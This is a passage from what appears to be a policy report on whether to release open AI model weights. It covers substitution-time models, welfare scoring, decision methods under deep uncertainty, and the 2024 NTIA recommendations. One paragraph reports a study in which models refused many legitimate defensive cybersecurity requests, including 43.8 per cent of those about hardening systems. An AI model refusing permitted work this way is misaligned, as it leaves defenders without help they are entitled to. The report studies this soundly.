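Nobody knows when an actor will find a substitute, so Commey models the wait with an exponential distribution. This assumes that an actor still looking has the same chance of succeeding next month however long it has already looked. The distribution has one parameter, the yearly rate λ. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the probability of finding a substitute within t years is 1 − e^(−λt).

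In the baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so they would wait an average of 1.05 and 1.43 years for a substitute. After one year, 61 per cent of adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders would have one.

The rates for separate routes add up. Suppose an adversary's total rate of 0.95 per year consists of 0.25 for theft, 0.30 for distillation and 0.40 for a foreign release. If China stopped publishing strong models, the total would fall to 0.55 and the average wait would rise from about one year to nearly two.

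The weakness of this set-up is that it treats the two groups' waits as independent. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, adversaries and defenders could download it on the same day. A release like that gives neither group a lead unless one has better hardware or more skill.

### The welfare formula

Commey scores each policy with

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I,

where the integral runs from the day of the decision into the indefinite future. The term b is the yearly benefit of access, including privacy, competition and local control. H is the yearly harm. I is a one-time loss, mainly because nobody can recall published weights. The factor e^(−ρt) discounts the future. With the baseline ρ of 0.35, a harm one year away counts for 70 per cent of the same harm today, and one two years away for half, so long-term effects carry little weight.

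Harm has two parts. Opportunistic attackers cause a yearly amount m. The rest depends on how far sophisticated adversaries are ahead of defenders:

gap = Δ₀ + q_S X_S − (q_D + ηn) X_D.

Δ₀ = 0.05 is the small lead that adversaries have without the AI. X_S for adversaries and X_D for defenders are 0 until the group has the capability and 1 afterwards. The AI adds q_S = 1.10 to adversaries and q_D = 0.95 to defenders. Defenders also gain from having more people, because extra maintainers look after different code. n is the share of defenders that a policy reaches, and η = 0.55 measures how much wider participation adds.

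The baseline score for safeguarded release is −1.11. Everyone has the AI from the first day, but the safeguards reduce its value to defenders by 13 per cent. The gap is 0.05 + 1.10 − 0.87 × 1.50 ≈ −0.16, a slight lead for defenders, which Commey's harm curve converts into 0.36 of harm a year. Opportunists add another 0.24, compared with 0.62 without safeguards. Subtracting the 0.36 and 0.24 from the yearly benefit of 0.34 leaves a loss of 0.26 a year. Discounting that loss over an endless future means dividing it by 0.35, which gives −0.73, and the one-time loss of 0.38 brings the score to −1.11. The units are arbitrary, so only the differences between policies matter.

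| Policy | Yearly benefit | Share of defenders reached | Yearly opportunistic misuse | One-time loss | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0 | −1.459 |
| Defender-first release | 0.17, then 0.34 | 0.48, then 1.00 | 0.02, then 0.24 | 0.38 at publication | −1.067 |
| Safeguarded release | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.38 | −1.112 |
| Minimally restricted release | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | −1.955 |

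Defender-first release comes out narrowly ahead, with a window of 1.72 years. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allows.

### Who gains access time from a restriction

Suppose the laboratory withholds its AI and an actor finds a substitute after T years. The actor then keeps the capability for good, which is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ years of access after discounting. Averaging over all the possible values of T gives

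A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

A rises with λ, so under a restriction adversaries get more access time than defenders exactly when their λ is higher. In the baseline, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90. Immediate release would give both groups 2.86, so withholding reduces adversaries' access by 0.77 discounted years and defenders' by 0.95. These are averages, and with the same rates defenders would still find a substitute first 42 per cent of the time.

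### What release adds by a given date

An official may care more about a particular date, such as a year from now. Release gives every actor access immediately. Under a restriction, an actor would have a probability of 1 − e^(−λt) of having found a substitute by then. The difference, e^(−λt), is the chance that it would still be waiting. Multiplying this by q, the usefulness of the AI to that actor, gives the capability that release adds by time t:

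q · e^(−λt).

With the baseline and a one-year horizon, release adds 1.10 × e^(−0.95) ≈ 0.43 to sophisticated adversaries and 0.95 × e^(−0.70) ≈ 0.47 to defenders. The AI is more useful to adversaries, but defenders gain slightly more because more of them would still be waiting.

Which group gains more from release depends on the date. At six months, release adds 0.68 to adversaries and 0.67 to defenders, and the two figures are equal at about seven months. An adversary planning an attack this season therefore gains more than defenders do. The result can also reverse. In one of Commey's examples, the AI is equally useful to both groups but defenders find substitutes much faster, at a rate of 1.5 against 0.2, so by the end of the year release adds 0.82 to adversaries and only 0.22 to defenders. Something similar could happen if American companies could buy hosted access to a comparable model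 and a sanctioned army could not.

Opportunistic attackers have a λ close to zero, so e^(−λt) is close to 1 and they gain almost the full usefulness of the AI. If that usefulness were 1.0, they would gain more than the other two groups combined.

These gains don't settle the policy, because a unit of capability does different amounts of good or harm in different hands. If every unit counted equally, release would add 0.47 of protection and 1.43 of danger in the first year, not counting the one-time loss. A unit of protection would have to be worth about three times as much as a unit of attack to offset that danger. Equal weighting probably overstates the case against release, since an amateur is likely to do less harm than a military hacking unit with the same AI. But there are many more amateurs, and nobody knows how much weight to give them.

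### The chance that a defender-first release works

Defenders who receive an AI early still have to turn it into working protection. Commey gives this step an exponential distribution too, with a rate μ of 2.5 a year, or just under five months on average. The head start works if the defenders finish before the adversary finds a substitute and before the laboratory publishes the weights at time τ. The probability is

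μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the adversary's rate. The fraction is the defenders' chance of winning the race if it had no time limit. The bracket is the chance that one side finishes before publication.

In the baseline, a three-month window works 42 per cent of the time, a six-month window 60 per cent and a one-year window 70 per cent. Even an unlimited window would work only 72 per cent of the time, because the adversary sometimes wins. If defenders deployed twice as fast, a six-month window would work 80 per cent of the time, more than an unlimited window at the baseline speed. Funding the testing and installation of patches may therefore help more than extending exclusive access.

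A faster adversary lowers these figures. If its average wait were six months, close to the recent lag estimates for hacking, λ would be 2 and even an endless window would succeed only 56 per cent of the time. In Commey's worst example, with slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and an adversary with λ = 4, a whole year of exclusive access succeeds 11 per cent of the time.

The formula describes one typical defender and leaves out patches that don't work, uneven progress between organisations, and leaks from the selected recipients. Commey also tested cases in which defenders and sophisticated adversaries both need time after publication to put the weights to use, as they would with an AI the size of Kimi K3. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, immediate safeguarded release did better than the defender-first window only when defenders were quicker to do so.

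### What decides the baseline result

Faster substitution always weakens the case for controlled access. In a simplified version where harm rises in proportion to capability, withholding the AI from sophisticated adversaries prevents only ρ/(λ + ρ) of the harm it would prevent if they had no substitute, or 27 per cent in the baseline. As λ rises, release may become better than control, and if so the change happens at a single value of λ. If opportunistic misuse is severe enough, control is better even when every foreign army already has an equivalent.

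Commey treats an adversary that already holds a substitute as a separate case. Withholding a model then doesn't affect the adversary's capability, so release is better if the yearly gains to defenders and other users, minus the added misuse, exceed ρ times the one-time loss. With the baseline values of 0.35 and 0.38, those net gains must exceed 0.13 a year. This case applies to an American company deciding whether to publish a model no stronger than Kimi K3, but not to one whose model is far ahead of anything foreign.

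Eventual release scores best in the baseline largely because of two assumptions. One is that safeguards deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse, although copies with the refusals removed are already easy to find. If safeguards deterred nobody and the other inputs stayed the same, the score for safeguarded release would fall from −1.11 to −2.21, and controlled access would be the best of the four policies. Safeguards must deter about 42 per cent of opportunistic misuse for immediate safeguarded release to match controlled access.

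The other assumption is that safeguarded release brings more than four times the yearly benefit of controlled access (0.34 versus 0.08). If every policy brought the same benefit, controlled access would again be best. Estimates of how much open weights are worth to American innovation are too poor to confirm or refute this ratio.

In one respect, though, the baseline favors controlled access, because it assigns that policy no one-time loss. A thief might steal the weights from the provider, or a government might abuse its control over the service. A loss as large as the one for safeguarded release would lower the score for controlled access to −1.84. Someone who doubts the safeguards and fears a theft could therefore prefer either policy, depending on how strongly they hold each view.

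### 2,048 sets of assumptions

Commey tested how much the ranking depends on the baseline by varying 13 inputs at once, and found the best policy for each of 2,048 combinations spread evenly across the ranges chosen for the inputs. Safeguarded release was best in 43.6 per cent of the combinations, defender-first release in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted release in 6.8 per cent.

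A figure of 43.6 per cent means that safeguarded release is best in that share of the combinations Commey chose to examine. These shares are not probabilities, because the combinations are not necessarily equally likely. For someone who expects severe misuse, the combinations with severe misuse matter most, and the results there are different. The table shows the percentage of combinations in which controlled access is best when one input is in the lowest or highest quarter of its range.

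| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries' speed in finding substitutes, relative to defenders | 25.3 | 12.9 |
| Harm from opportunistic misuse | 2.5 | 38.2 |
| One-time loss if the controlled system fails | 25.8 | 12.7 |
| Other benefits of wider access | 31.5 | 6.5 |

Opportunistic misuse affects the result more than the speed of foreign substitution, which gets most of the attention in Washington. Defensive productivity also has a large effect. Safeguarded release wins at 26.8 per cent of points when wider participation adds little to defence and at 60.4 per cent when it adds a lot.

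The overall shares also change with the ranges, even when the formulas stay the same. Commey repeated the exercise with every range narrower and then wider. Controlled access won at 7.7 per cent of points in the narrow version and 32.3 per cent in the wide one. Minimally restricted release rose from 0.5 to 10.6 per cent. Safeguarded release won most often in every version, but in the wide one it led controlled access by only 33.4 to 32.3 per cent. The wide ranges include cases where openness has no benefits beyond those of controlled access, and cases where misuse is almost 30 per cent worse than the worst case in the original ranges.

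Defender-first release won at 642 of the original points, but its lead was less than 0.01 at 118 of them, compared with a median lead of 0.227 across all the points. Commey also kept several inputs fixed, including the discount rate and the share of defenders each policy reaches. The order of the benefits never changed, so no combination gave controlled access a larger benefit than open release.

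### Other formal models of release

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) examines the timing of a release more closely. In its model, a laboratory chooses how many weeks of exclusive access to give defenders, and then a defender races to repair software flaws before an attacker exploits them. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from a published patch. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine more weeks to install. Five simulated security experts, all running on GPT-5.1, used benchmark results to estimate each step's chance of success in a given week.

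If both sides have Claude Mythos Preview, the estimates give the attacker an average of about 7 weeks (1/0.31 + 1/0.26) and the defender, because of its extra steps, about 10 weeks to ship a patch (1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1). If the attacker has only the older Opus 4.6, the attacker's average rises to nearly 12 weeks and the defender ships first. Giving both sides better AI at the same time barely helped the defender in these calculations, and the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview.

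Landolt and colleagues found that a period of exclusive access was best in 80 to 95 per cent of random draws, depending on which pair of models they compared. Those percentages reflect disagreement among the simulated experts, and they depend on how much harm the researchers had to assume delay would cause. The best length for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks when they considered two software flaws but only 12 when they considered one, so the best length is much less certain than the finding that some exclusive access is better than none.

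Landolt and colleagues also assume that attackers stay one generation behind until the laboratory releases the AI to everyone. Commey's formula allows attackers to find a substitute during the window, and under its baseline a 24-week window would work only 58 per cent of the time. Landolt and colleagues do not distinguish between publishing weights and selling hosted access to the public, so their result supports giving defenders access first whether or not the weights are ever published.

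Two other models explain why companies publish. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) describes a race in which each developer wants to be as far ahead of its best rival as possible. Openness brings a developer outside contributions and a better reputation, but also helps its rivals. A developer that is far behind loses little by helping the leaders, so it has more reason to publish. This fits what happened in 2026, when Chinese companies published models that trailed the best American ones. But the paper measures social welfare as total scientific progress, so a release can never do harm in its model.

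Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study how a developer sets its fee and its degree of openness when a competitor is about to arrive. They find that a law requiring full openness can backfire. A developer may charge little at first so that customers gain experience with its product and stay. If the law makes it too easy to leave, the developer stops trying to keep them and raises the fee, and customers may then adapt the AI less than before. This is a useful warning about mandates, but the analysis does not include attackers.

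The models that include attackers take foreign releases as given, and the models of competition between developers leave attackers out. None connects the two, although an American release might lead Chinese companies to publish more or to keep their next model private. None covers security over a series of releases either, so they don't capture how small increases in risk add up. The official in Commey's model also counts gains and losses regardless of which country they fall in, whereas American national security policy is meant to distinguish between countries.

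Rare catastrophes also get little attention. Commey's harm curve steepens as adversaries pull ahead, but it soon straightens, so doubling a large gap only about doubles the harm. To include a pandemic, the analyst would have to count it in the one-time loss and supply the size of that loss. Landolt and colleagues cover only software, where a patch can remove the weakness.

### Six quantities nobody has measured

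Better formulas would not solve the main problem, which is missing data. Commey lists six quantities that the calculation needs and that remain unmeasured:

1. how long sophisticated adversaries take to get an adequate substitute by any route;
2. how much time and money different kinds of defenders need to get an adequate substitute that they may legally use;
3. how long defenders take to turn access into tested protection that is actually in place;
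4. how many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do;
5. how much extra defensive work wider participation produces, and whether capability is cheaper to turn into attack or into protection;
6. how often providers' controls block legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems.

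The published lag figures don't fill the first gap, because an adversary may get a substitute earlier through theft or later if it is short of chips.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides partial evidence on the third. It studies the effects of early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing by comparing 13 large American participants with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The participants more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4 per cent.

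The share of disclosed flaws that were exploited fell because more flaws were disclosed while the number exploited stayed the same. The study is therefore good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers, but weaker evidence that attacks became rarer. It follows flaws only until the vendor fixes them, so it can't show whether users installed the patches. Glasswing's first participants were also among the best-resourced defenders in the world, whereas the case for open weights rests mainly on defenders with fewer resources.

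Zhang and colleagues found that the rest of the process has hardly sped up. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from one disclosure programme, the median time from a report to a released fix stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. Adding the roughly 63 days that Landolt and colleagues allow for installation gives five to six months, slightly longer than Commey's baseline of just under five. But when researchers sent reports in bulk to outside maintainers, only 5 to 26 per cent were fixed. An early copy of the AI would not have protected anyone from the flaws that were left unfixed.

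Mosk also provides some evidence about the fifth quantity. Outside researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, had no access to Mythos Preview. After the launch, those who had previously worked only on the participants' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many as before in other companies' software. Giving a few large companies a strong AI can therefore free independent researchers to examine code that the AI has not reached, a benefit that Commey's formula leaves out.

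On the sixth, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models refused 12.2 per cent of the requests overall, and 43.8 per cent of those about making systems harder to attack. They refused 21.8 per cent of requests in which users said they were authorised, against 11.6 per cent of the others. When the researchers reworded the first group to remove the claim of authority, refusals fell to 13.7 per cent, so the claim itself seems to have made refusal more likely. The models date from 2024 and the users were students, so today's rates for professionals could be higher or lower. The study also didn't measure how long anyone would have waited for an exception, which matters to a company with an intruder in its network.

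The quantities that involve attackers will be the hardest to measure. Companies can record how quickly they install a patch or how often a provider refuses their requests, and Commey asks them to keep such records. But a foreign intelligence service won't disclose when it obtained a substitute, and criminals can run an AI in private.

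## How to choose a policy when the probabilities are unknown

Officials have to decide whether to allow a release even though they may never know some of the numbers in Commey's formula. Planners of airports, flood defences and climate policy have faced the same problem for longer, and have developed ways to choose a policy without agreeing on the probabilities.

### Ordinary risk and deep uncertainty

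An insurance company can't know which of its customers' houses will burn down next year, but it can estimate from its records how many will and set a price accordingly. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called this calculable kind of ignorance "risk" and kept the word "uncertainty" for what nobody can calculate. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) describes several levels in between. For example, someone choosing a supermarket queue can estimate the odds, while someone who leaves an umbrella in the car has prepared for rain without estimating how likely it is.

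The hardest cases involve "deep uncertainty", which exists when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the system works, how probable its possible states are, or how to value the outcomes. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) gave this definition in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They took the phrase from a talk by the economist Kenneth Arrow about climate policy.

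Open weights qualify on all of these grounds. Commey and Landolt's team built different models of the contest between attackers and defenders. Nobody knows the chance that Beijing will stop approving releases. Two officials who agreed on every fact could still disagree about how much a start-up's savings should count against extra attacks on hospitals. NTIA's *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits* applied the phrase to AI in 2024. NTIA could not tell, for example, whether open weights help hackers more than they help research on defence. Better measurement might answer that question, but it could not show how to weigh privacy against the risk of a pandemic.

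When uncertainty is deep, a best guess can be wrong, but planners are often tempted to rely on one. Marchau and colleagues give the example of the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France. Most traffic forecasts left out competition from cheap airlines and price cuts by the ferries, and twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still carried fewer passengers than predicted. AISI's forecast that no model released in 2026 would solve "Zero Energy" proved wrong much sooner.

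### Testing each policy against many futures

Lempert and colleagues developed a method called robust decision making. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) explains that it aims for better decisions rather than better predictions. An analyst first lists what officials could do, what they cannot control, how they would judge the results and how all these might be connected. For a release decision, the things they cannot control include how soon a foreign developer publishes an equally strong model and how long hospitals take to install patches. A computer then combines different values of these unknowns into hundreds to millions of possible futures and scores every policy in each one.

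Next, the analyst uses a computer to search for futures in which the policy that looks best does badly, and looks for what those futures have in common. Suppose a six-month head start for defenders fails mainly when a foreign equivalent appears within three months and hospitals take more than a year to patch. Officials could add money for patching, or a rule that ends the head start early, and the analyst would run all the futures again. Some failures usually remain after several rounds. Officials then know which futures the policy fails in and have to judge whether they can accept that risk.

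Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century, scoring the results by four sets of values. No fixed policy was robust, whether it kept to the existing course or began a crash effort. The best-performing policy set environmental targets ten years ahead, adjusted the effort every year and eased off if the cost rose too high. The researchers then tested that policy against surprises invented by a group of RAND experts.

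A robust policy does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in most futures, though it may be the best in very few. If one policy comes first in 600 of 1,000 futures and is disastrous in the other 400, a policy that comes a close second in all 1,000 is more robust. The share of Commey's 2,048 combinations in which each policy came first therefore doesn't show which policy is robust.

The method's main weakness is that it only tests futures the analyst thought to include. In mid-2025 an analyst might have left out a future with a downloadable model that could attack a whole network unaided, and the results would have been out of date within a year. Lempert and colleagues advise including doubtful futures, because leaving out an important one does more damage than keeping an impossible one.

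The work is also expensive. Marchau and colleagues think it is worth doing when the uncertainty is deep, the system is complex and officials have many options. Policy for an unpublished American model meets these conditions, but policy for Kimi K3's weights doesn't, because the United States has few options left for controlling them.

### Minimax regret

To compare policies across futures, Lempert and colleagues measure regret, an idea they take from the statistician L. J. Savage. The regret of policy j in future f is

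max over all policies of [performance in f] − [performance of j in f],

or how much worse the policy turned out than the best choice for someone who had known the future in advance.

Suppose releasing a model would bring a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but, if the model is dangerous, would also cause a single harm of 100. An official can allow the release now, never allow it, or wait one period, learn whether the model is dangerous and release it only if it is safe. A foreign rival may publish an equally harmful model in the meantime, also causing a harm of 100, but the total harm stays at 100 if both models are public. The table gives the result of each policy, with its regret in brackets.

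| Future | Release now | Wait and learn | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is safe | 20 (0) | 10 (10) | 0 (20) |
| Model is dangerous, rival does not publish | −80 (80) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Model is dangerous, rival publishes | −80 (0) | −100 (20) | −100 (20) |
| Largest regret | 80 | 20 | 20 |

Savage's rule, minimax regret, is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. It needs no probabilities, and here it rules out immediate release. But it ranks waiting and never releasing equally, even though waiting does better if the model is safe and just as well if it isn't. Lempert and colleagues list this among the rule's faults, noting that it often yields no single best policy.

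A worse fault is that the rule can give too much weight to an unlikely catastrophe. If the harm were 10,000 instead of 100, the largest regret from immediate release would be 9,980, whether the chance of that harm was one in five or one in a billion. Anyone who wanted a ban could justify it by adding a terrible enough future to the table, and an opponent could add one in which withholding the model loses the country a war. Lempert and colleagues therefore look for policies with small regret across a wide range of futures, instead of focusing on the worst one. If they use probabilities at all, they do so late in the analysis, to ask how different the probabilities would have to be to change the choice.

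### Signposts, triggers and sell-by dates

A policy can be robust because it changes as evidence arrives. Marchau and colleagues illustrate this with Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, where planners wanted to keep the airport's share of European traffic without exposing more people to noise. In their example plan, the airport designs a new runway but doesn't build it. Climate change might alter the winds and reduce the capacity of the existing runways, so the planners monitor wind conditions and start construction if conditions deteriorate far enough. The condition they monitor is called a signpost, and the level at which they act is called a trigger. They prepare the response in advance so that they don't have to debate it again when the trigger is reached.

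The plan also includes hedges, steps taken now against something that may never happen. For example, the airport prepares to adapt its terminal in case its main airline, KLM, moves to Paris. Hugging Face's advice to keep a capable model ready on one's own machines before an attack is also a hedge.

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) adds the order in which policies can follow one another. It deals with water management in the Rhine delta, where rising seas and changing rainfall will eventually make some measures inadequate. Each measure has a tipping point, after which it no longer meets its goal. The date it reaches that point, its "sell-by date", depends on how the future turns out. A rough estimate is enough, such as 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest. The paper shows the choices as a metro map, where each measure is a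 line and its tipping point is a station where planners have to change to another line.

Withholding a model, too, protects people only until an equivalent is free to download. Lag estimates suggest that an open-weight equivalent of a model that can solve "Zero Energy" could appear between March 2027 and February 2028. Defenders have to start before then, because finding flaws, fixing them and installing the patches takes five to six months. If they began when AISI announced its result on 1 December 2026, they would finish in May 2027 at the earliest, after the first plausible date. The signpost that triggers a response therefore has to be what closed models can do, because waiting for an open-weight equivalent would be too late.

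Lempert and colleagues warn that officials sometimes pretend to be adaptive to put off a hard choice. Specifying in advance what would trigger a policy change and what the response would be makes this harder. A flexible plan may also discourage developers from paying for training runs, because the rules on publishing the results could change before a run finishes.

A government can move from withholding a model's weights to publishing them, but it cannot withdraw them afterward.

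### What waiting is worth

Economists had already studied such one-way choices. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. A developer who waits can still build later, but nobody can restore the wilderness. If people expect to learn more, leaving the land untouched has an extra value that a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Economists call this quasi-option value, or simply option value. The OECD credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher and to the economist Claude Henry, who published in the same year, and lists three conditions that must all hold: uncertainty, an irreversible act, and a chance to learn.

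Ignoring the rival for now, suppose the model in the table has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. Releasing it at once brings 20 in benefits and an average harm of 20 (0.2 × 100), so it is worth 0. Waiting gives up the first period's benefit, but in the second period the official releases the model if it turns out to be safe, which is 80 per cent likely, and gains 10. Waiting is therefore worth 8 (0.8 × 10). Someone who overlooked the chance to learn would value withholding the model at 0, so the option value is 8.

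Now add the rival, which publishes an equally harmful model with probability r. If the model is dangerous, waiting no longer prevents the harm whenever the rival publishes. This costs 0.2 × r × 100 on average, so waiting is worth

8 − 20r.

Immediate release is still worth 0, because the rival's model adds no harm to what has already happened. Waiting is better only when r is below 0.4. The official could also publish once the rival had done the damage, and collect the second period's benefit of 10. Waiting would then be worth 8 − 18r and would be better when r is below about 0.44.

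The 20 per cent was an assumption, and under deep uncertainty nobody can vouch for it. Call it p instead. Immediate release is worth 20 − 100p, and waiting is worth 10(1 − p) − 100pr. The two are equal when

p = 1 / (9 − 10r).

| Chance that the rival publishes (r) | Waiting is better if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 14% |
| 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 33% |
| 0.8 or more | Never |

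An official who is sure that r is above 0.8 doesn't need to know how dangerous the model is, because waiting is the worse choice either way. If no rival is close, waiting is the better choice whenever the chance of danger is above one in nine. Disputes about the danger matter most between these two extremes. Two experts who put the chance of danger at 15 and 30 per cent would give the same advice if r were 0.2 but opposite advice if it were 0.4.

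The chance r also grows with the length of the wait. If foreign developers take six months on average to publish an equal model, and the chance of publication is the same each month until it happens, r passes 0.4 after about three months. A shorter wait also gives up less benefit. If the official learned the answer after a fifth of the first period, waiting would be worth 14.4 − 20r and would be the best choice until r reached 0.72. A delay can therefore be justified for a test that takes weeks even when it wouldn't be for a year-long study.

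### When waiting cannot be undone either

The example treats publication as the only irreversible act, but the OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, as when a company buys equipment that has only one use. A delay could also permanently lose customers. If foreign customers adopted a Chinese model during the wait and half of them never came back, the second period would bring 5 instead of 10. Waiting would then be worth 4 − 20r and would be the best choice only when r was below 0.2.

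Lost customers seem easier to recover than published weights. DoorDash told Congress that it could switch most of its uses to another model almost immediately. A developer's willingness to publish may be harder to recover than its customers. Meta resumed releasing weights in August 2026, but Chinese models had taken the lead in the meantime.

Missed repairs can also cause permanent harm, since stolen medical records stay stolen. If the model would have prevented a loss of 8 during the first period, that loss would cancel the advantage of waiting, even with no rival. This objection is weaker when selected defenders can use the model before publication, as the participants in Project Glasswing did. The loss then falls on defenders without early access.

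Waiting also has to produce knowledge. Suppose a test catches a dangerous model only some of the time, with probability d, and the official releases whatever passes. A dangerous model that slips through brings 10 and does 100 of harm, so without a rival waiting is worth

8 − 18(1 − d).

If testing catches 80 per cent of dangerous models, waiting is worth 4.4. If it catches fewer than about 56 per cent, waiting is worth less than immediate release. Waiting has no option value if nobody tests the models during the delay.

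Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explains that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", meaning that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. This is only partly true for AI. A laboratory can put a model through hostile training before publishing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and learn what an attacker could make it do. But it can learn how many criminals will bother to do this, or how many small companies will find a use for the model, only after people have the weights.

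A developer could release a small version first to find out whether the model is dangerous. Suppose the small version brings a fifth of the benefit, does a fifth of the harm if the model is dangerous, and settles the question within one period. If no rival interferes, releasing the small version first, and the full model only if the small one proves safe, is worth 2 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (2 − 20) = 6.4. That is less than the 8 from learning the answer without releasing anything, but much better than the 0 from releasing the full model at once. But a small model may be harmless when a large one is not, since some hacking abilities have appeared quite suddenly as models improved.

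Foreign releases are another source of evidence. The United States can watch what attackers do with GLM-5.3 without publishing anything itself. But this evidence arrives slowly and is of little use for judging much stronger American models.

The argument for waiting also depends on which action an official would postpone. NTIA's *Recommendations* kept open the option to restrict later models, while leaving developers free to publish in the meantime. In Arrow and Fisher's terms, this postpones the reversible act, since a government can repeal a restriction but cannot recall published weights. Postponing restrictions makes sense if the models released in the meantime add little danger, or if a restriction would permanently drive developers out of the field.

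## The 2024 NTIA report: gather evidence before fixing a policy

In 2024 the Commerce Department had to advise the president on open-weight models when there was little good evidence for or against restricting them. The department's NTIA recommended letting developers keep publishing model weights while the government measured the risks and prepared to intervene. Less than six months later President Trump revoked the executive order that had required the study, but his administration has since adopted parts of the plan, mostly after AI models became good at hacking.

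Section 4.6 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October, required the commerce secretary to consult the public about open-weight models and recommend a policy. NTIA asked for comments in February 2024, received 332 and held two public events. It published its report on 30 July. NTIA relied mainly on these contributions and existing research rather than new tests of models, so it was better able to describe disagreements than to settle them.

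### Restrict, monitor or promote

NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compared three options, one of which was to restrict publication. The government could ban the release of some weights, control their export, or license the firms that receive them. It could also require staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access while studying the effects. Supporters hoped to keep models trained on biological data away from would-be weapon makers and to deny rival states models to build on. NTIA replied that restrictions could slow safety research and drive talent and investment abroad, and that the risks would remain if other countries kept publishing. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software. A rule based on size would also miss the small image models that people use to make sexual images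 of children.

The opposite option was to accept openness, or promote it through subsidies and government purchasing. This would burden developers least, and it might help universities regain ground they had lost to companies in AI research. But the government would learn less about new dangers, and an amateur could obtain a model that created a new biological or hacking threat.

NTIA chose to monitor open-weight models and build the capacity to respond. This approach lets the government target particular risks while the public keeps the benefits of open models. It also costs many agencies money, burdens small companies and could expose trade secrets. NTIA admitted that a poorly run programme could waste public money without reducing the risks much.

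The NTIA report recommended monitoring mainly because the evidence showed neither that restrictions were warranted nor that they never would be. It added that a ban would cut off much of the evidence needed to decide. That is true of evidence about how people use open models, but less true of evidence about dangerous abilities, which a laboratory can test for before a release. Monitoring differs from simply accepting the risks only if the government builds the means to detect danger and act on it.

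### Collecting and judging the evidence

NTIA wanted the government to begin with closed models, because their abilities usually appear later in open-weight ones. It recommended auditing the strongest closed models, making the audits compulsory where the law allowed, and giving independent researchers access. The government would also decide which models need testing before their developers publish the weights, and make the results public as far as possible.

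The plan centres on a portfolio of risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, officials would choose at least one indicator to watch, a threshold, and a set of possible responses. An indicator can be technical, such as how well an AI agent acts without help, or social, such as how many people use a system. NTIA was most interested in leading indicators, which warn of a danger before an open-weight model can cause it. This closely resembles the signposts and triggers that planners use for airports and flood defences.

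In judging the evidence, officials would measure the "policymaking runway", NTIA's name for the lag between closed models gaining a capability and open models matching it. They would also need a better way to choose which models to watch, because the size threshold in President Biden's order, tens of billions of parameters, soon became outdated. Within six months Meta released Llama 3 8B, which was too small to qualify but beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. Some tools for designing biological molecules are smaller still, with only hundreds of millions of parameters. NTIA therefore listed ten factors to consider, including training data, computing power, number of users and performance on particular tasks. Judging them would take lawyers and social scientists as well as engineers.

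The government would consider acting once a threshold was crossed and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It could then stop a model's release altogether, allow hosted access only, or order websites not to distribute the weights. It could also use measures that don't target the weights, such as restricting dangerous materials or improving the filters that catch fraudulent emails. NTIA thought such measures would often reduce risk more than controls on weights. It did not examine in detail which laws would permit the restrictions.

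### NTIA's example: who could build a weapon?

An appendix applies the method to the risk that AI models let more people build a weapon. The first indicator is how much education a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help, from a specialised doctorate down to none. The second is how easily that person can get the materials. Experts would estimate both, beginning with adversarial tests of the best open and closed models.

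The answers lead to a square in a grid of possible responses. "Models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models of certain kinds. "Materials" means restricting the physical ingredients, and "fine-tuning" means imposing security controls on customers who retrain closed models with certain data.

| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
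|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Any of the three | Any of the three | Any of the three | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Materials |
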